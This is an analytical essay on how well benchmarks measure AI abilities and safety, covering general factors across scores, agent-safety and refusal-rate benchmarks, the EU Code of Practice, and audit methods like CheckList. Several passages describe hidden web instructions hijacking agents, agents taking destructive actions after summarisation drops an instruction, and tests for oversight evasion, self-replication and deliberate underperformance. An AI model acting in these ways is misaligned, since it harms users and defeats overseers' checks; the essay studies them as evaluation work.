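A ranking by average accuracy can also be stable while every system on it fails the same people. For example, the systems trained on ImageNet might all be bad at recognising bridegrooms in Hyderabad, and the same system would still rank first.

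Salaudeen and Hardt write that their result concerns benchmarks as a tool for advancing science, and that nobody should assume it extends to scores as measures of what a system can do. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the decision to use a system as a further inference with its own conditions, such as whether the rule for acting on a score reflects the real consequences of mistakes and is fair to different groups. The marketing claims that most worry Raji and colleagues usually involve this further inference.

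### One ability behind many scores

If rankings agree across many different tests, the tests may all measure the same thing. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, was responsible. A similar general ability in language models would be a serious answer to Raji and colleagues, because it could supply the missing theory of which tasks can stand in for which others. A few tests might then replace many.

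A *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The simplest model of it is

score on benchmark *j* = loading of benchmark *j* × general factor + remainder

Scores here are in standard deviations above or below the average system. Each benchmark's *loading* measures how closely its scores follow the general factor. The remainder is everything else, including luck and skills that only that benchmark needs.

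Suppose a mathematics test has a loading of 0.9 on the general factor, a law test 0.8 and a poetry test 0.3. A system two standard deviations above average on the general factor should score about 1.8 standard deviations above average in mathematics, 1.6 in law and 0.6 in poetry, though its actual scores also depend on the remainders. If the remainders are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, which is 0.72 for mathematics and law but 0.27 for mathematics and poetry. The share of a test's variation that comes from the general factor is the square of its loading, which is 81 percent for mathematics and 9 percent for poetry.

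Researchers see only the scores, so they calculate the correlations between tests and look for loadings that would produce those correlations. If one factor reproduces the correlations well, they have found a general factor among those tests.

### What the studies found

Researchers who look for a general factor in benchmark scores usually find one. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports that Ilić and Gignac studied 591 language models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Their general factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's parameter count. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that they preferred to call what they had found "achievement" rather than intelligence.

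*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tests shared. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, since bigger models tend to do better at everything. When he removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He then built a statistical model that separated size from a set of more specific abilities. It predicted scores on tests not used to fit it better than an existing method did.

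Zhu's study is the most recent of these and covers much stronger systems. It uses a 6 July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, for which one organisation runs all the tests. The leaderboard had 548 configurations, each consisting of one model at one setting for how much effort it spends on an answer. Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Four of the twelve are "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid professional work or the use of software tools over many steps. The other eight test things such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions.

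Every pair of the twelve benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the common variance. Zhu extracted three factors for comparison, because the usual statistical rule gave only one, whose share would be 100 percent by definition. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set before the analysis. On this evidence, a separate column for economic work looks hard to justify.

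Zhu got a different result in another test, which hid one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven accounted for 77.1 percent of the variation in the hidden scores, and a summary with three factors accounted for 80.8 percent. The three-factor summary's average squared error was lower by 0.037 (95 percent interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, so the benchmarks contain some structure that a single number doesn't capture.

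However, the result depends on the statistical method. It holds for linear methods, which add up weighted factors, and reverses for methods based on decision trees, which split the systems into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree methods made worse predictions overall, which is a reason to prefer the linear result, but the plan had not specified which method would count. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, so the gain is not evidence of a special ability for economic work.

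The two tests can disagree because one is harder to pass. A pattern counts as a new factor only if it explains more variation than would appear in a table of random numbers of the same size, which is difficult with only 96 configurations. A small, consistent improvement in prediction is easier to detect.

The 77 percent may be the more useful number for a buyer, who can use a model's average on eleven of these benchmarks to predict its place on the twelfth with a typical error of about half a standard deviation. That is much better than guessing, though it would not separate two models of similar quality.

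### What a shared time trend can do

Zhu's first factor also follows the calendar. A model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in it (50.5 percent).

For example, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, taller children generally know more words because they are older. Among the ten-year-olds alone, height barely predicts vocabulary.

The same can happen with language models. Suppose four models from 2023 score 10 or 20 in mathematics and 20 or 30 in poetry, with one model for each combination. Four models from 2025 score 70 or 80 in mathematics and 80 or 90 in poetry, again with one for each combination. Within each year the two skills are uncorrelated, so a model's mathematics score doesn't help predict its poetry score. But across all eight models the correlation is 0.97, and a factor analysis would find a very strong general factor.

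Researchers can check for this by measuring how much better or worse each model is than expected from its release date, then looking for a general factor in those differences. Krakauer did this for 19 models on five benchmarks. The share of total variation explained by the first component, which is similar to the first factor, fell from 90 to 77 percent, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the uncertainty is so large that the true change could be zero, or more than twice as big.

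So the trend explains part of the general factor but probably not all of it, because models released at about the same time still tend to be good or bad at many things together. The trend also reflects real improvement, since newer models are better at most of what these benchmarks test. But if all the scores rose because developers worked on all those skills, the correlation reflects what developers chose to work on, and a skill that nobody worked on may not have risen with the rest.

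Krakauer also found hints that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among models released after September 2024, when developers began to train some models specifically for long chains of reasoning. The second figure is based on only four models, so this evidence is tentative.

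Even a general factor that survives every correction need not be a single ability. Psychologists have argued about this for a century. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests will correlate if each draws on many small skills and they share some of those skills. A mathematics problem and a legal question both require a model to read carefully and follow instructions, and that alone would make scores on the two rise together. Krakauer distinguishes the correlation between scores from the theory that one underlying capacity causes it, and the studies of language models establish only the correlation.

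### Abilities that nobody tested

The poetry test in the earlier example had a loading of 0.3. If researchers leave it out, the two remaining tests have a correlation of 0.72 and the general factor looks strong. The researchers couldn't tell from their data that poetry barely depends on it. They need a benchmark's scores to estimate its loading, so they can't know the loading of an ability that has no benchmark.

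Twelve correlated benchmarks give some reason to expect that a thirteenth of the same sort will correlate with them. Zhu tested this directly by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven, and the predictions worked well. But those eleven always included similar benchmarks. When the hidden one was economic, for example, the other three economic benchmarks were still available. Zhu calls hiding all four at once "the sharper test we did not run". It would have better simulated an ability that nobody had tested.

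The choice of benchmarks also limits what a factor can describe. Zhu kept only benchmarks with scores for at least 60 models, and left the one benchmark with pictures out of the main analysis because too few models had been tested on it. Both decisions are reasonable, since a factor analysis needs complete data. But the resulting factor is general across tests that had already been run on many developers' text models, and there is no reason to think those tests are typical of everything people might want a model to do.

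Correlations also don't measure how well the systems do. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero points for storing long-term memories. If every system in a study scored zero on an ability, those scores would not vary, so they could not correlate with any others and would drop out of the analysis. A general factor could then account for nearly all the variation in the remaining scores even though no system had that ability.

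Zhang and colleagues found the clearest general factor after giving models equal preparation for each benchmark. A single component then accounted for 86 percent of the variation across 24 benchmarks. This is better evidence than a correlation between scores from unprepared models, because it removes accidental differences in preparation. But each model had just been trained for the benchmark it was about to take, so the component describes how well a model learns a task from examples. That resembles the kind of generality Raji and colleagues were willing to accept, in which learning from one task carries over to another, but it is not the same as competence at tasks the model has not been prepared for.

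### What the critique has to concede

Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful for comparing methods, but later evidence supports giving this use more weight than their paper does. A benchmark with badly chosen categories and careless labels can still identify better methods, and its rankings can hold on very different data. For comparing methods, it hardly matters that no theory guided the choice of tasks. The complaint about "samples of convenience" applies much more to treating the score as a measure of an ability than to using the benchmark to decide what to build next.

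Benchmark scores also give some evidence about performance beyond the tests themselves. Scores on a dozen benchmarks predict scores on similar ones fairly well, and a model that does badly on most of them is unlikely to be the best on the next one. Experiments are needed to find out how far this extends, and so far they have covered similar tests much more thoroughly than unfamiliar kinds of work.

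Freiesleben and Zezulka suggest a milder version of the critique's main claim. In their view, a score can support a broad conclusion only when combined with the right assumptions, and broader conclusions need stronger assumptions. Someone could therefore justify a general claim one day with a good theory and a lot of evidence. They agree with Raji and colleagues that suites like SuperGLUE may lack a task defined clearly enough for a benchmark to represent.

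The same demand applies to bad scores. In 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how the lives of American 15-year-olds had turned out, including their school grades and whether their families were short of money. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. But the data covered only about 4,200 families, with nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each, and interviews with some of the families revealed factors missing from the survey. One child had done better at school than the models predicted because of strong support from people outside the immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that such predictions will probably be poor with the data researchers usually have, rather than that life outcomes are unpredictable.

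## Safety evaluations presented as comprehensive

A developer deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know more than how it ranks against others, because the safest of ten systems could still help someone build a weapon. The developer would like to say that the system is safe, but that claim covers every situation in which people will use the system, including the ones nobody thought to test.

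A single confirmed failure shows that a system can do a certain kind of harm, but even a thousand passes don't show that it can't, because the next request may be unlike any that were tested. An incomplete suite is therefore much better at revealing danger than at establishing safety, so Raji and colleagues' objection matters most when the results are good.

A failure is evidence that a harm is possible only if the failure is real. ToolEmu tests AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, but it has a language model imitate the tools instead of running them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who checked the failures ToolEmu flagged judged 68.8 percent of them to be real-world risks. Nearly a third of the apparent failures therefore proved little. Even a real failure shows only that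 a harm is possible, not how often it would happen.

A system can also pass a safety test for the wrong reason. In the WASP test, web pages contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent that reads them. These attacks partly succeeded in up to 86 percent of cases, but the agents often lacked the skill to finish what the attacker wanted. WASP's creators called this "security by incompetence", and an agent protected this way could become more dangerous just by becoming more capable.

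Tests for dangerous abilities are conclusive only when the model succeeds. One working cyberattack shows that a model can write them, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for help with making explosives, drawn independently and at random from all such requests, and refuses every one. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this clean record is

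(1 − *p*)^1000

If the failure rate were about 0.3 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials would be about 5 percent. So after 1,000 clean trials, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 0.3 percent. For *n* clean trials, the limit is about 3/*n*.

Testers would need about 3 million clean trials to bring the limit down to one in a million. Someone who wants the instructions can also keep asking. At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, they have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one answer in 1,000 independent attempts.

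The trials also have to be independent. If the testers wrote 10 requests and reworded each 100 times, and the model treats all versions of a request alike, they have only 10 independent trials, and the limit is about 26 percent.

The calculation gives no limit on the failure rate for kinds of request that the testers left out. Suppose the 1,000 requests were all single messages in English, while 10 percent of real requests are in other languages or come at the end of a long conversation. If the model fails on all of that 10 percent, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 0.3 percent + 0.1 × 100 percent, or about 10.3 percent.

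Published tests often use far fewer than 1,000 trials. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on 50 cases from InjecAgent, another test of hidden instructions, and ten of the models had no failures. The 95 percent intervals for those ten models' failure rates run from 0 to 7 percent. These intervals slightly understate the uncertainty, because the team took the first 25 cases of each of two types instead of drawing cases at random.

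### What 210 safety benchmarks test

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk they test for. They used a scheme from risk management that classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

| Kind of risk | Example of a test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
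| People know about it and understand it | Fixed prompts that tend to provoke abusive text | 170 |
| People know about it but don't fully understand it | A program that searches for new ways around a model's safeguards | 33 |
| Researchers elsewhere understand it, but safety testers overlook it | Checking how a model copes with data unlike its training data | 5 |
| Nobody foresaw it | Letting several agents interact and watching for surprises | 2 |

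The count in the last row is only 2 partly because of how unforeseen risks are defined. Once someone has written a question to test for a risk, the risk is no longer unforeseen, so a fixed set of questions can hardly test for unforeseen risks. The two exceptions both produce many new situations and observe the results. One has a language model write the tests, and the other has models play against and alongside each other. More benchmarks of the usual kind would probably not raise the count much.

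The way benchmarks report results also hides differences in severity. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, so insulting a user and explaining how to grow a pathogen can each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. In 143 of the benchmarks, the model replies to a single isolated message. Nearly all (198) include some acknowledgement of uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer, but only 72 explicitly list the risks they cover.

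Yu and colleagues say these counts indicate trends and are not precise measurements. They found papers by keyword and classified benchmarks until new batches revealed no new patterns, after about 160, then added 50 more to make sure. This is a sensible way to find every type of problem, but it doesn't make the sample representative.

### From refusal rates to harm in use

A refusal rate leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest correcting for this with

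(1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

where prevalence is the share of all requests that are of that kind. If a model refuses 90 percent of requests for violent content, and 1 percent of all requests are for violent content, then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so about one request in 1,000 gets violent content in reply.

An illustration of the method uses Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024. It takes refusal rates from the safety benchmark AIR 2024 and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots.

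| Content | Refusal rate | Share of all requests | Unrefused, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate or abuse | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

(Yu and colleagues' main table mixes up the figures for violent and sexual content. The numbers above follow their appendix, which agrees with the formula.)

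The refusal rates are all between 80 and 98 percent, but the last column varies by a factor of about 1,000, mostly because people make some kinds of request far more often than others. The model is far too old for these numbers to describe current systems. Even for old systems, the method makes two large assumptions: that the benchmark's prompts resemble what people really type, and that every reply that isn't a refusal is a failure. The failures also differ in severity, since many requests for sexual content may be harmless fiction between adults, while one bad answer about self-harm could lead to a death.

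The formula also undermines Yu and colleagues' suggestion to treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use. Claude 3 Haiku answered 19.4 percent of the benchmark's requests for sexual content, but the formula gives a rate of 1.15 percent for such answers across all requests. Testers who choose difficult prompts can also find a failure rate far higher than ordinary users would see. A benchmark can therefore overstate or understate the risk, and we can't tell which without knowing how its prompts compare with real ones.

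Yu and colleagues also tested newer models on scenarios in which American teenagers discuss their mental health with a chatbot. For suicide attempts that caused an injury, they estimated 14 times as much potential harm from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate replies 12.5 percent of the time, but the researchers estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol has about 46,200 such conversations a month, compared with 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5. Dividing the harm scores by the number of conversations gives about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, so GPT-5.6 Sol has less potential harm per conversation. A regulator might care most about the total, while harm per conversation is more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot.

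Severity is harder to include. Yu and colleagues work through the example of a chatbot with 1,000 daily users that sometimes reproduces copyrighted text:

- The users send about 3.65 million requests a year, and about 1 percent of these, or 36,500, try to get around the chatbot's safeguards.
- The chatbot fails on 0.6 percent of them, which makes 219 failures.
- About 0.2 percent of failures lead to a legal claim, which makes 0.44 claims a year.
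- A typical award is $31,591, so the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

The team treats this as an order-of-magnitude illustration, and the second step assumes that every attempt to get around the safeguards concerns copyright. The last step is also flawed because the $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the few enormous awards. If awards form a bell curve on that scale, the ordinary average is around $400,000, and the expected cost is nearer $180,000. Rare extreme cases could matter even more for harms much worse than copyright infringement, and they are the cases a benchmark is least likely to contain.

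### Whether tests of agent safety agree

Scores on different capability tests tend to rise and fall together, which is one reason to trust an incomplete suite of them. Li and colleagues checked whether the same is true of safety tests for agents. They ran 12 models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. The table shows five of the models, and higher percentages mean a model is less safe.

| Model | Carrying out harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | Obeying hidden instructions (AgentDojo) | Obeying hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Breaking rules to meet a target (ODCV-Bench) |
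|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The result was 0.10, no better than chance, and they concluded that the choice of benchmark can reverse which model is judged safer.

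The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The four benchmarks test three different risks, and there is no reason to expect a model that refuses harmful tasks to also be good at ignoring hidden instructions. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same risk, and ten of the 12 models tied at zero on InjecAgent, which leaves almost no ranking to compare with AgentDojo's.

The AgentDojo results are also strange. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave in to every attack there but resisted all 50 on InjecAgent, while Grok 4.20, the worst or second worst on the other three benchmarks, did best. Li and colleagues take the results as genuine because the models ranked in much the same order across AgentDojo's different simulated workplaces, but the orders would match just as well if someone had accidentally reversed the scale. Nothing in the paper proves such a mistake, but *W* depends heavily on this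 column. It is about 0.2 when recalculated from the published table with the standard correction for ties. Reversing AgentDojo's column raises it to nearly 0.6, which would be fairly good agreement.

It remains unclear how closely tests of agent safety agree. If they measure separate things, a good result on one cannot replace a result on another, and gaps in coverage matter more for safety than for general ability. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend reporting capability, safe behaviour and openness about testing separately instead of combining them into one safety score. In the sources they reviewed, they found no single protocol that covered several aspects of safety and that developers had applied consistently across leading models.

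Li and colleagues' survey of 40 agent-safety benchmarks gives stronger evidence that a long list of topics can be misleading. Seven of the benchmarks are mainly about an agent's memory, but most of these test whether an attacker can plant false information there. None tests what happens when an agent on a long task runs out of context space and its software summarises the earlier text, dropping an instruction such as "confirm before acting". This has already led agents to take destructive actions in real use, with no attacker involved. The range of settings is also narrow, with 34 of the 40 benchmarks using simulated environments and only one using a live environment.

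### Comparing benchmarks with the European code

European regulators have written their own list of what developers should examine. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those that could cause large-scale harm. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how they can do this. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups responsible for its safety and security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

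In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well popular benchmarks cover the code's list of worrying abilities and tendencies. They collected 194,955 questions and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each one with the items on the list it tested. On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's questions tested the tendency to "hallucinate" (make things up), and 31.2 percent tested unreliable performance. A question can have several labels, so these figures can't be added together. No question tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. Prandi and colleagues call this a critical blind spot, because these abilities are central to fears that people could lose control of AI.

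The questions came from only six benchmarks, which test social bias, common sense, common misconceptions, academic knowledge and difficult reasoning. None was designed to test for loss of control. Prandi and colleagues started from a list of benchmarks that five large developers had reported using, then left out those for programming and mathematics, as well as a test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported using. Leaving out the SecureBio test helps explain why they found only 17 questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

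MMLU supplied 115,700 of the questions, but its test contains only 14,042. The rest appear to be the other questions in MMLU's public files, with 1,816 for practice and tuning and 99,842 extra training questions taken from other datasets. If so, about half of the whole collection was never part of a test. The extra questions would inflate the raw counts but have less effect on the 61.6 percent, which is an average of the six benchmarks' own percentages. They can't explain why some categories have no questions, since removing questions would not add any to those categories.

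The labels are also applied loosely. Prandi and colleagues say that MMLU mostly tests hallucination incidentally, because they count a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. By that definition, almost any quiz tests for hallucination. The model also labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully. It applied the hallucination label to exactly the same number of questions, which suggests that it was assigning the two labels together indiscriminately.

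To check the model's labels, experts classified 597 of the questions, and the model's labels matched theirs well overall. But a sample of that size would probably include none of the 17 weapons questions, so the check can't show whether the model labels rare categories correctly. The zeros are still believable, given what the six benchmarks are for.

Prandi and colleagues overstate coverage most for "harmful manipulation", one of four risks that the code singles out. They report that 88.2 percent of the questions cover it and conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure such risks. They reached this figure by adding up the totals for hallucination, bias and three other labels, which counts some questions more than once. It also counts factual errors, such as a wrong date in a history quiz, as manipulation. Only 642 questions, about 0.3 percent, test whether a model can manipulate,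 persuade or deceive.

Prandi and colleagues say that six benchmarks are not the whole field, and that companies also pay for specialised tests, which are often confidential. Their argument is about the evidence that companies commonly make public. Caban (2026) left out that qualification in *Measurement Without Validity* when citing the result as an example of tests that miss important parts of what they should measure. Caban wrote that the three missing abilities get "zero coverage across the entire public benchmark corpus", but Prandi and colleagues had written "the entire benchmark corpus", meaning the six benchmarks.

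The added word makes the claim false. Caban treated six benchmarks as if they were all the public ones, in a passage about tests that cover too little. Li and colleagues list six benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 that focus on autonomy and control. RepliBench has 86 tasks that test whether an agent could copy itself to other computers, and AgentMisalignment tests for attempts to avoid oversight.

### What the code asks for beyond benchmarks

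Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone cannot provide the evidence that the code requires. That is correct, but the code never suggests that they could. Benchmarks are one of its examples of ways to evaluate a model, alongside attempts to make the model misbehave, simulations, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Developers must include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour, which is what Yu and colleagues found in almost no benchmarks. The code also calls its list of possible sources of risk "non-exhaustive", so checking every item would not prove that an assessment was complete. (The final list has 14 abilities, one more than Prandi and colleagues used. The addition is the ability to cause serious and lasting violations of fundamental rights.)

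Several requirements address ways a model can pass a test without being safe. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as people who might misuse it would, and must give the model tools similar to those it will have in use. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, developers must leave a safety margin for weak testing and for improvements after the test. They must keep monitoring the model once it is on the market, and state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for its safety would no longer hold.

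Other people must be able to check the work. Developers must generally bring in qualified outside evaluators, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A developer's report to the European AI Office must include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five examples without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent, so they mainly let officials see what the test involved.

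Much of this depends on words like "appropriate" and "adequate", which developers and regulators may interpret differently. But the code treats a score as one piece of evidence in a wider argument, which is close to what Raji and colleagues wanted.

Benchmark scores matter most in one of the code's exemptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a given risk if it may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has already been through the process. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one, apart from minor differences, on relevant "light-weight benchmarks". This assumes that a model that does no better on the benchmarks is no more capable elsewhere. That is reasonable for a smaller version of the same model, but much riskier for a model with extra training in biology, whose new skills might not show up on any of the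 benchmarks. The code therefore also requires that the developer foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in its design or abilities that could materially raise the risk. In the biology case, the developer's knowledge of the training would be a better warning than the scores.

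## Other ways to examine broad abilities

Developers know how their models were trained, and no score includes that evidence. Raji and colleagues want evaluators to use more kinds of evidence in general. They would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and examine broader abilities by other methods, which they describe in an appendix to the 2021 paper.

Raji and colleagues take their idea of good evaluation from the origin of the word "benchmark", a mark on a building that showed surveyors where to set up a level support for their measuring rod. Surveyors map the land rather than track who has gone furthest along a trail. Most of the methods in the appendix similarly describe where a system works and where it fails, which makes it hard to compare many systems quickly. Raji and colleagues see this as a strength because they want researchers to learn how to improve the next system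 instead of declaring a winner.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Items written to cover a planned list of input types | A failure rate for each type | How often users produce each type, or what happens with types missing from the list |
| Audit | A test set with similar numbers of items from each group | An error rate for each group | Why the rates differ |
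| Adversarial pairs | Two nearly identical items, one of which the system gets wrong | A point where the system's ability breaks down | How often it fails overall |
| Error analysis | The system's mistakes | Patterns in those mistakes | Weaknesses that the test never triggered |
| Disaggregated analysis | Ordinary results, with a group label for each item | A separate score for each group | Differences within a group |
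| Counterfactual analysis | An item and a copy with one detail changed | The effect of that detail on the answer | The effect of details nobody changed |
| Ablation | The system with one component removed | The change in performance | What the component adds in a different system |
| Measuring other properties | Records of energy use, memory use or repeated training | Running costs and stability | Whether the answers are any good |

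(Raji and colleagues say little about what these methods miss, so most of the last column is an addition to their account.)

A simple form of error analysis is a confusion matrix, a table that compares the correct labels with the system's and shows which categories it mixes up. People can also read the mistakes and notice patterns that no program was written to detect, such as a tendency to misjudge sarcasm. Reading the mistakes can uncover serious problems that barely affect a score. For example, a translation system that drops the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence with a one-word change, and the usual automatic measures of translation quality are bad at detecting such errors.

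In an ablation study, researchers remove a component of a system and measure how its performance changes. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, named the method in 1975 after similar studies in biology. Researchers can also remove part of the training data or part of each test item. If a system answers questions about a passage equally well without the passage, it must be relying on clues in the questions. Ablation can mislead when two components do the same job, because removing either one changes little even if removing both would make the system fail.

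Stability matters most for systems that need regular retraining. For example, a program that finds the names of public figures in news stories has to be retrained as new people become famous, and its owner will want to know whether small changes in the training data make it much worse.

### CheckList, a test suite from 2020

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a method called CheckList for building test suites. The tester fills in a grid. Its rows are ten abilities, including vocabulary, negation, fairness, logic and a grasp of the order of events. Its columns are three types of test:

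- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple items with known answers.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as a typing error.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should push the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make it more positive.

Testers can produce many items from one template. For example, software can replace "didn't", "love" and "food" in the sentence "I didn't love the food" with words from prepared lists and generate every combination.

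In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on three commercial services for detecting whether a text was favourable, and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that they had trained on the film reviews in GLUE. The table shows some of the failure rates, which are historical and not evidence about current systems.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
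| Sentences like "The food is not poor" are not negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" are not negative | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| A writer's present opinion outweighs a past one | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Changing a place name leaves the answer alone | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
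| Swapping two neighbouring letters leaves the answer alone | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |

A test suite can reveal failures that a benchmark misses, as BERT's results show. BERT labelled 92.7 percent of the film-review sentences correctly, and 91.5 percent of those that contained a negation, so the benchmark showed no particular problem with negation. But it failed 84.8 percent of the sentences saying that a plane had turned out not to be awful. The switch from films to planes doesn't explain this, because BERT made no mistakes on simple sentences like "I despised that aircraft". Film reviews probably contain enough other clues for a system to guess right without handling the negation.

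Some of the other failures are less informative. BERT failed 94.6 percent of tests with neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but it had been trained only on positive and negative labels. Ribeiro and colleagues also chose to publish tests with high failure rates, so the average of those rates doesn't measure how well the systems worked overall.

The method was useful even to people who had already tested their system thoroughly. The Microsoft team responsible for one of the commercial services had its own tests for negation and years of customer complaints to learn from, but in a session of about five hours it found many faults it hadn't known about.

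In a separate experiment, 18 people with experience in language processing each spent two hours looking for faults in BERT. Those who worked without help found an average of 2.2 significant faults, those who received only the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. Each group had only six people, but the list seems to have helped far more than the templates did. Ribeiro and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, but people could still use it to find faults.

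They also caution that passing a test does not prove a model is fair. The commercial services correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, which they take to show only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

### Gender Shades, an audit from 2018

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three commercial programs that labelled photographed faces as male or female. Two widely used sets of test photographs consisted mostly of people with lighter skin (79.6 and 86.2 percent), so errors on darker faces had little effect on the overall score.

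They made a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high proportions of women in parliament and their range of skin colours. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. Buolamwini and Gebru then split the scale in half and combined it with gender to make four groups. They tested the programs in April and May 2017, so these error rates are also history:

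| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as the share of a program's "female" or "male" labels that were wrong. Their totals and group sizes fit together only if the figures are the share of people in each group whom the program mislabelled, which is also how they discuss them.)

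The balance of the test set makes a large difference to the overall figure. Darker women made up only 4.4 percent of one of the older sets. If Microsoft's program had the same error rates for each group there, its overall error rate would be

0.044 × 20.8 + 0.160 × 6.0 + 0.202 × 1.7 + 0.594 × 0.0 ≈ 2.2 percent

instead of 6.3 percent, although the program would be no better for anyone.

Splitting the results by skin type alone would also have hidden that nearly all of Face++'s gap between darker and lighter faces came from darker women. Face++ made far more mistakes on darker faces overall, but slightly fewer on darker men than on lighter men.

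The photographs could have caused the differences, because the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were good and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8 percent of the darker women there and made no errors in the other groups.

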